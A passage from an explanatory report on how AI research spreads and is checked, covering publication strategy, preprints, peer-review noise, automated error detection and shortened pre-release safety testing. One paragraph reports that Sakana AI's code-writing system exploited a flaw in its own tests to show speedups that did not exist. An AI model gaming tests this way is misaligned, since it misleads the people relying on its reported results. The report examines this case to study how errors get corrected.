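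The gap does show that closed companies can't keep a given level of overall performance to themselves for long. If a company launched a model and held back the paper for six months, open-weight models could match its scores before the paper appeared. The paper might still be valuable, because the company's method could be cheaper or more reliable than those the open-weight developers used.

### Is it worth a company's while to publish?

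The main argument against publishing is that rivals can use the results for free. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still profit from it because patents protect it. In the article that Roughly Daily reprints, Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosing technical advances. Google patented parts of the transformer, for example, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays Google for using it.

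Publishing costs a company more the longer its secret would otherwise have lasted. Suppose a lead over rivals is worth $20 million a month, and rivals would need 12 months to catch up without the paper but only 4 with it. Publishing immediately then costs the company eight months of its lead, or $160 million. If rivals would catch up in 5 months anyway, by hiring staff or doing their own research, publishing immediately costs only $20 million, and waiting six months to publish costs nothing because they have already caught up. Delaying publication can make sense for a company that wants both the lead and the credit, although outsiders with other uses for the method have to wait.

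Publishing may help a company hire researchers. DeepMind made 49% of the major AI laboratories' research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less attractive.

But secrecy is only one possible reason for the fall. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, higher pay elsewhere and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Both companies disclose little about their best models, yet in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one it lost, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio had dropped to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Many researchers will evidently accept secrecy if the job is attractive in other ways.

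Publishing also lets other people improve a method at their own expense. Google was free to use the faster versions of the transformer that Salesforce's researchers published. The value of this depends on what the company sells. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google also has its own applications, cloud service and chips. Google should have more reason to publish than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it rents out computing power and can profit when others build on its research, but DeepMind still tightened its publication rules.

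## Does faster spread go with weaker checking?

Researchers often build on AI findings before anyone has reviewed them, and conferences are struggling to review all the papers they receive. But when many people read a finding early, they also catch mistakes, so the fastest-spreading findings aren't necessarily the least reliable. Reviewers judge a paper's argument and experiments, whereas a company or regulator has to find out whether a product works for the people who will use it. A product can therefore be tested well or badly whether or not the paper behind it is sound.

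### Use before review

Tang and colleagues found a gap of ten weeks between an AI preprint and its first citation. NeurIPS takes twice as long to reach a decision, so other researchers can easily cite a paper before its reviewers have finished.

Preprints also reach regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research cited in public comments on AI regulation. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when the commenter wrote. Different types of commenter relied on preprints to about the same extent.

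Only 43.5% of the 921 preprints they cited later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Earlier work had found a rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints, probably higher because the more recent preprints have had less time to be published. An unreviewed paper may be correct, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* takes the lack of review as a sign that research is early, not that it is poor. Still, regulators are receiving evidence that no referee has approved, and some of it may never be reviewed. Journals also increasingly cite uncurated preprints, according to *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026).

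arXiv has become stricter about some papers. In October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, it stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that hadn't passed peer review. The rule doesn't cover papers that report new methods, which are the ones most likely to lead to products.

### How consistent was conference review?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how much its decisions depend on who does the reviewing by having two independent committees review the same sample of papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) analyses the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

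| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a rerun of either conference would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. They agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only 3 were on both lists. But review didn't become noticeably less consistent between the two experiments, even though submissions grew more than fivefold.

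The experiments measured how often committees agreed, not how often they caught mistakes. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed on 203 papers. NeurIPS rejected only four of these for a fatal flaw, and in two other cases the committees couldn't agree on whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how good or important a paper was. The experiment also couldn't measure how many errors both committees missed.

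### Mistakes that got past reviewers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for missed errors in 2,500 papers already published by two leading conferences and a journal. The checker looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR.

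Human experts examined 316 of the checker's flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, but 31% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that could affect how readers interpret or reuse the results.

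Longer appendices can't fully explain the rise at NeurIPS, because it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. Rushing to meet conference deadlines is another possible cause. But the journal in the study, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, takes submissions all year, and its 2025 papers averaged 5.5 flagged mistakes, between the averages for the two conferences. Some of those papers may have started as conference submissions, so deadlines could still have contributed.

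*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found invented references, which language models sometimes produce, in about 300 papers from conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. These references were more common in publicly posted submissions than in accepted papers, which suggests that reviewers filtered some out. However, accepted papers with invented references became more common at one of the 2025 conferences.

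### The load on reviewers now

The NeurIPS experiments took place before the steepest growth in submissions. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. Assuming two hours per review, they estimate that the 2026 reviews took 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools make it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. They then limited each author to five papers, but the total still exceeded that range. Each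 of the 99 committee members would have about 17 papers if each paper had only one reader, and most need several.

Conferences have also recruited many more reviewers. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), ICLR's submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025, and its reviewer list grew by 105%. At NeurIPS the increases were 38% and 50%. But the number of area chairs, who recommend the decisions, grew by only 32% at ICLR and 19% at NeurIPS. Conferences can add reviewers quickly, but new reviewers take time to gain experience, and the size of the list doesn't measure how many hours each person worked.

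ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. For 2027, it allows each author only one such paper.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* how much a first review reveals about a paper. They compare how far reviewers of the same paper disagree with how far papers differ from one another, and they call this ratio the noise, *v*. Two reviews of the same paper then have a correlation of

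1/(1 + *v*),

and two separate averages of *k* reviews each have a correlation of *k*/(*k* + *v*). Between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, *v* rose from 2.73 to 4.21. The correlation between single reviews therefore fell from 0.27 to 0.19, and between averages of three reviews it would fall from 0.52 to 0.42.

Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference at each year's level of noise. The simulated reviewers rejected 13% of the best tenth of papers in 2023 and 25% in 2027. "Best" here means the papers that would score highest if a great many people reviewed them, so an error that every reviewer overlooks wouldn't lower a paper's rank.

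Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the change up to 2025, because reviewers' scores for the same paper varied no more widely than in 2023. Fewer papers stood out, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. The sharper decline in 2027 came mostly from changes to the process. By early November, papers had an average of 3.1 reviews, compared with about 3.9 the year before, and reviewers could choose from four ratings instead of six.

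First reviews may exaggerate the decline. Ratings after author replies and reviewer discussion showed no clear rise in noise between 2018 and 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues warn that reviewers can agree more without being more accurate, and their simulated score changes made paper selection worse. But the simulation left out what real reviewers learned from the authors' replies.

Some papers now get no review. In December 2026 the computational biologist Stephen Turner wrote that a journal had rejected his team's paper because the journal was receiving more submissions than it could review (Turner, *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*). The preprint was already online, so other researchers could use the work anyway.

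### Polished writing and AI reviewers

A reviewer short of time may take good writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) show that language models have made this sign unreliable. They searched about 2.1 million preprints, posted to three large archives between January 2018 and June 2024, for word patterns typical of AI-assisted text.

Among preprints posted since 2023, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue when the preprint showed no signs of AI assistance, and a lower chance when it did. Reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The method can't identify every AI-assisted paper, because it uses only abstracts and tends to miss papers whose authors edited the AI's text heavily.

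Authors also posted more papers once they started using language models. On arXiv, excluding core AI fields, the increase was 36% relative to similar authors who didn't use them. Across the three archives, they began citing work that was about four and a half months newer. The same tools may therefore help new findings spread while making weak ones harder to recognise. But Kusumegi and colleagues can't rule out that authors started using language models when they were becoming more productive anyway.

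Reviewers use language models too, and conferences have little control over how. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference that had over 24,000 papers in 2026. Some reviewers could use language models in limited ways, and others could not use them at all. Scores and decisions were almost the same under both rules. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI on reviewing.

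### How early readers can help

Preprints may improve checking because they let many more people look for errors. Suppose each of three conference reviewers has a 10% chance of noticing a certain mistake. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 27%. If 50 other people read the preprint less carefully, each with a 3% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that at least one of those 50 notices it is 78%. These figures assume that readers notice mistakes independently and that anyone who finds one reports it.

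For 2027, STOC requires authors to post their papers on arXiv before the conference deadline, so anyone can read them three months before STOC announces its decisions. The organisers hope this will discourage authors from submitting unfinished drafts. It also lets reviewers use language models without breaking confidentiality, since the papers are already public.

Automated checks can be fast enough to run before a paper spreads. STOC offered authors automatic feedback before its 2026 conference deadline. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built proposed correct fixes for 76% of the mistakes it identified. Authors who run such a tool before posting can remove some errors without delaying the paper by more than a day or so.

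Two well-known cases from 2025 show how much the speed of correction depends on what authors share. On 20 February, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes GPU code, and reported that it made common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster. The company published the code, and other programmers started running it immediately. Within about a day, one of them had measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large gain. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the company's tests.

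The other case began in November 2024, when a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials using an AI tool. Newspapers covered the result and other researchers cited it before any journal had published it. Six months after its release, in May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked arXiv to remove the paper.

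Both results spread quickly. Anyone with a suitable GPU could test Sakana's code, but readers of the MIT paper couldn't see the company's data. Open code makes replication cheap only when the code is enough to repeat the experiment. Training a large model again can cost millions of dollars even if its developer publishes all the code. Two well-known cases also can't show how often errors get corrected, because errors that nobody finds don't become well known.

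*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that unreviewed preprints can correct errors that peer review would protect. Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer to a research question and a share *s* of papers repeat it. The other authors work carefully and get the right answer with probability *q*. Reviewers who rely on the same AI accept only a share *r* of the papers that contradict it. Most of the published papers will still be right as long as

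*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)).

If *q* is 0.8 and reviewers accept half of the dissenting papers, most published papers give the wrong answer once more than 17% of papers repeat the AI. Someone who reads all the preprints sees every dissenting paper, so *r* is 1 and the threshold rises to 37.5%. This assumes that reviewers share the AI's mistake. If they knew the right answer, the published record would be more accurate than the preprints.

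### Do fast-spreading papers contain more errors?

A simple count of corrections would make popular papers look less reliable than equally sound obscure ones, because more people check them. Suppose 10% of papers in each group contain a serious error, and readers find 60% of the errors in popular papers but only 10% of those in obscure ones. The known error rates would be 6% and 1%, so popular papers would seem six times as likely to contain a serious error.

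The studies of conference review and citation described so far don't settle whether faster spread goes with weaker checking. Bianchi et al. counted mistakes but didn't compare quickly and slowly cited papers. Li et al. and Tang et al. measured citation speed but didn't count mistakes. Mistakes per paper and citation speed have both changed in recent years, but so have many other things about AI research, including paper length and writing tools.

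Evidence from outside AI addresses part of the attention problem. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had repeated in large replication projects. Because all of these papers had been seriously checked, differences in scrutiny mattered much less. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, and the gap remained after the failures became public. One possible reason is that reviewers accept weaker evidence for surprising results. However, the study measured how often researchers cited the papers, not how soon, and most of the experiments were on people, not computers.

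An automatic checker could provide a similar comparison for AI, because it examines obscure papers as thoroughly as famous ones. Researchers could run it on the first public version of papers from the same subfield and year, then compare those that spread quickly with those that spread slowly. They would have to use the first version because readers of popular papers may report mistakes that later versions correct. They would also need to compare papers of similar length and type, since a paper with more equations has more places for errors.

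Even that wouldn't show whether early release causes errors. Feldman and colleagues suggested an experiment that could help, in which conference organisers would ask authors to take part and randomly choose which of their papers to post as drafts before review. Feldman and colleagues wanted to measure the effect on citations, but the organisers could also count the errors in both groups at acceptance and a year later. If early readers help catch mistakes, the papers posted early should contain fewer uncorrected ones after that year.

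### Testing products before release

Less testing shortens the commercialisation lag. Suppose a company normally needs 24 months to get from a paper to a product, including six months of testing. If it cuts the testing to one week, the lag falls by almost a quarter, even though the finding doesn't spread any faster and engineers don't build the product any faster. A shorter lag could therefore come from weaker checking instead of faster diffusion.

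OpenAI seems to have shortened its safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had given staff and outside groups only days to assess the safety of its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that they had discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

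Automation can make a short test as thorough as a long one when a computer can ask and mark the questions. It helps less when people need time to think of new ways to misuse a model. The reported pressure on testing also came from competition between companies, which could just as easily arise if none of them published research. The change at OpenAI is evidence that products can reach the market sooner with less checking, but it doesn't show that faster diffusion was the cause.

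Outsiders can also lack the information they need when a product goes on sale. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card. In medicine, the gap can last much longer. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2024 that 226 of 521 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (43%) had no published clinical validation. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial.

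A device without published validation may still have been tested, because manufacturers can give a regulator data that they don't publish. Many devices also reach the American market because the regulator judges them similar enough to an existing device, and this route may not require new clinical trials. Still, doctors and patients can't examine unpublished tests, and independent researchers can't look for mistakes in them.

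### Evaluations of models that developers have already replaced

A product test is less useful to customers if the product has changed by the time the test is published. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models, identified the newest model tested in each, and checked whether its developer had since released a successor.

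In 2026, 97% of the publications that tested a model with a known successor appeared after the successor's release, compared with 69% in 2023. Part of this rise was almost inevitable, because most of the models tested in 2023 had been available for less than a year. But the share also rose between 2025 and 2026, from 92% to 97%, even though the typical model tested was slightly younger in 2026 (531 days, down from 557).

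One explanation is that developers are replacing models sooner. An evaluation published 15 months after a model's release still describes the developer's current model if new ones come out every 18 months, but it is two models behind if they come out every 6 months. Scientists' use of each model may also peak sooner than before, which would add to the problem, though the evidence for this is uncertain.

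Medical research has a similar delay. Gabashvili cites a study by Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) of 5,343 medical publications that named a specific generative AI model. The newest model in each was typically 14.2 months old at publication, and a newer release was available in 94% of cases. Gabashvili also found a median age of 14.2 months when looking only at health-related publications.

Slow peer review explains only a minority of the cases in which journal articles fall behind the latest model. Gabashvili found 538 journal articles with a known successor model and usable submission and publication dates. Of these, 494 (92%) were published after the successor's release, and journals had received 398 of the 494 (80.6%) after that release too. If every journal had published its articles on the day they arrived, 74% would still have been behind the latest model.

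The typical model was already 299 days old at submission, and the journal then took a median of 137 days to publish the article. The first 299 days could include the time before researchers began using the model, the experiments, the writing and any rejections by other journals. Faster review at those journals would save some of that time, so the calculation slightly understates what faster review could achieve. But faster review wouldn't shorten the time researchers spend on the study before first submitting it.

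Automated testing hasn't clearly solved the problem either. Gabashvili found no clear difference in model age at submission or posting between human-assessed and automated evaluations, after adjusting for the model, the field and other differences. But the estimate is very imprecise because the type of assessor was known for only 40% of the publications.

Preprints tested somewhat newer models than journal articles did. The models in preprints were typically 218 days old at posting. After adjustment for year and source, they were about 109 days younger than the models in journal articles at submission. But the preprints and journal articles were different studies, not two versions of the same ones, and the difference was no longer significant when Gabashvili adjusted for more factors. Researchers who post preprints may simply start testing new models sooner.

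The release of a new model doesn't make an evaluation of the old one wrong, and many customers keep using older models. Some findings will apply to the new model too, but a customer can't know which without further tests. A hospital that wants to use a developer's latest model can often look up its general benchmark scores within days of release, but may have to wait more than a year for a published study of how well it answers medical questions.
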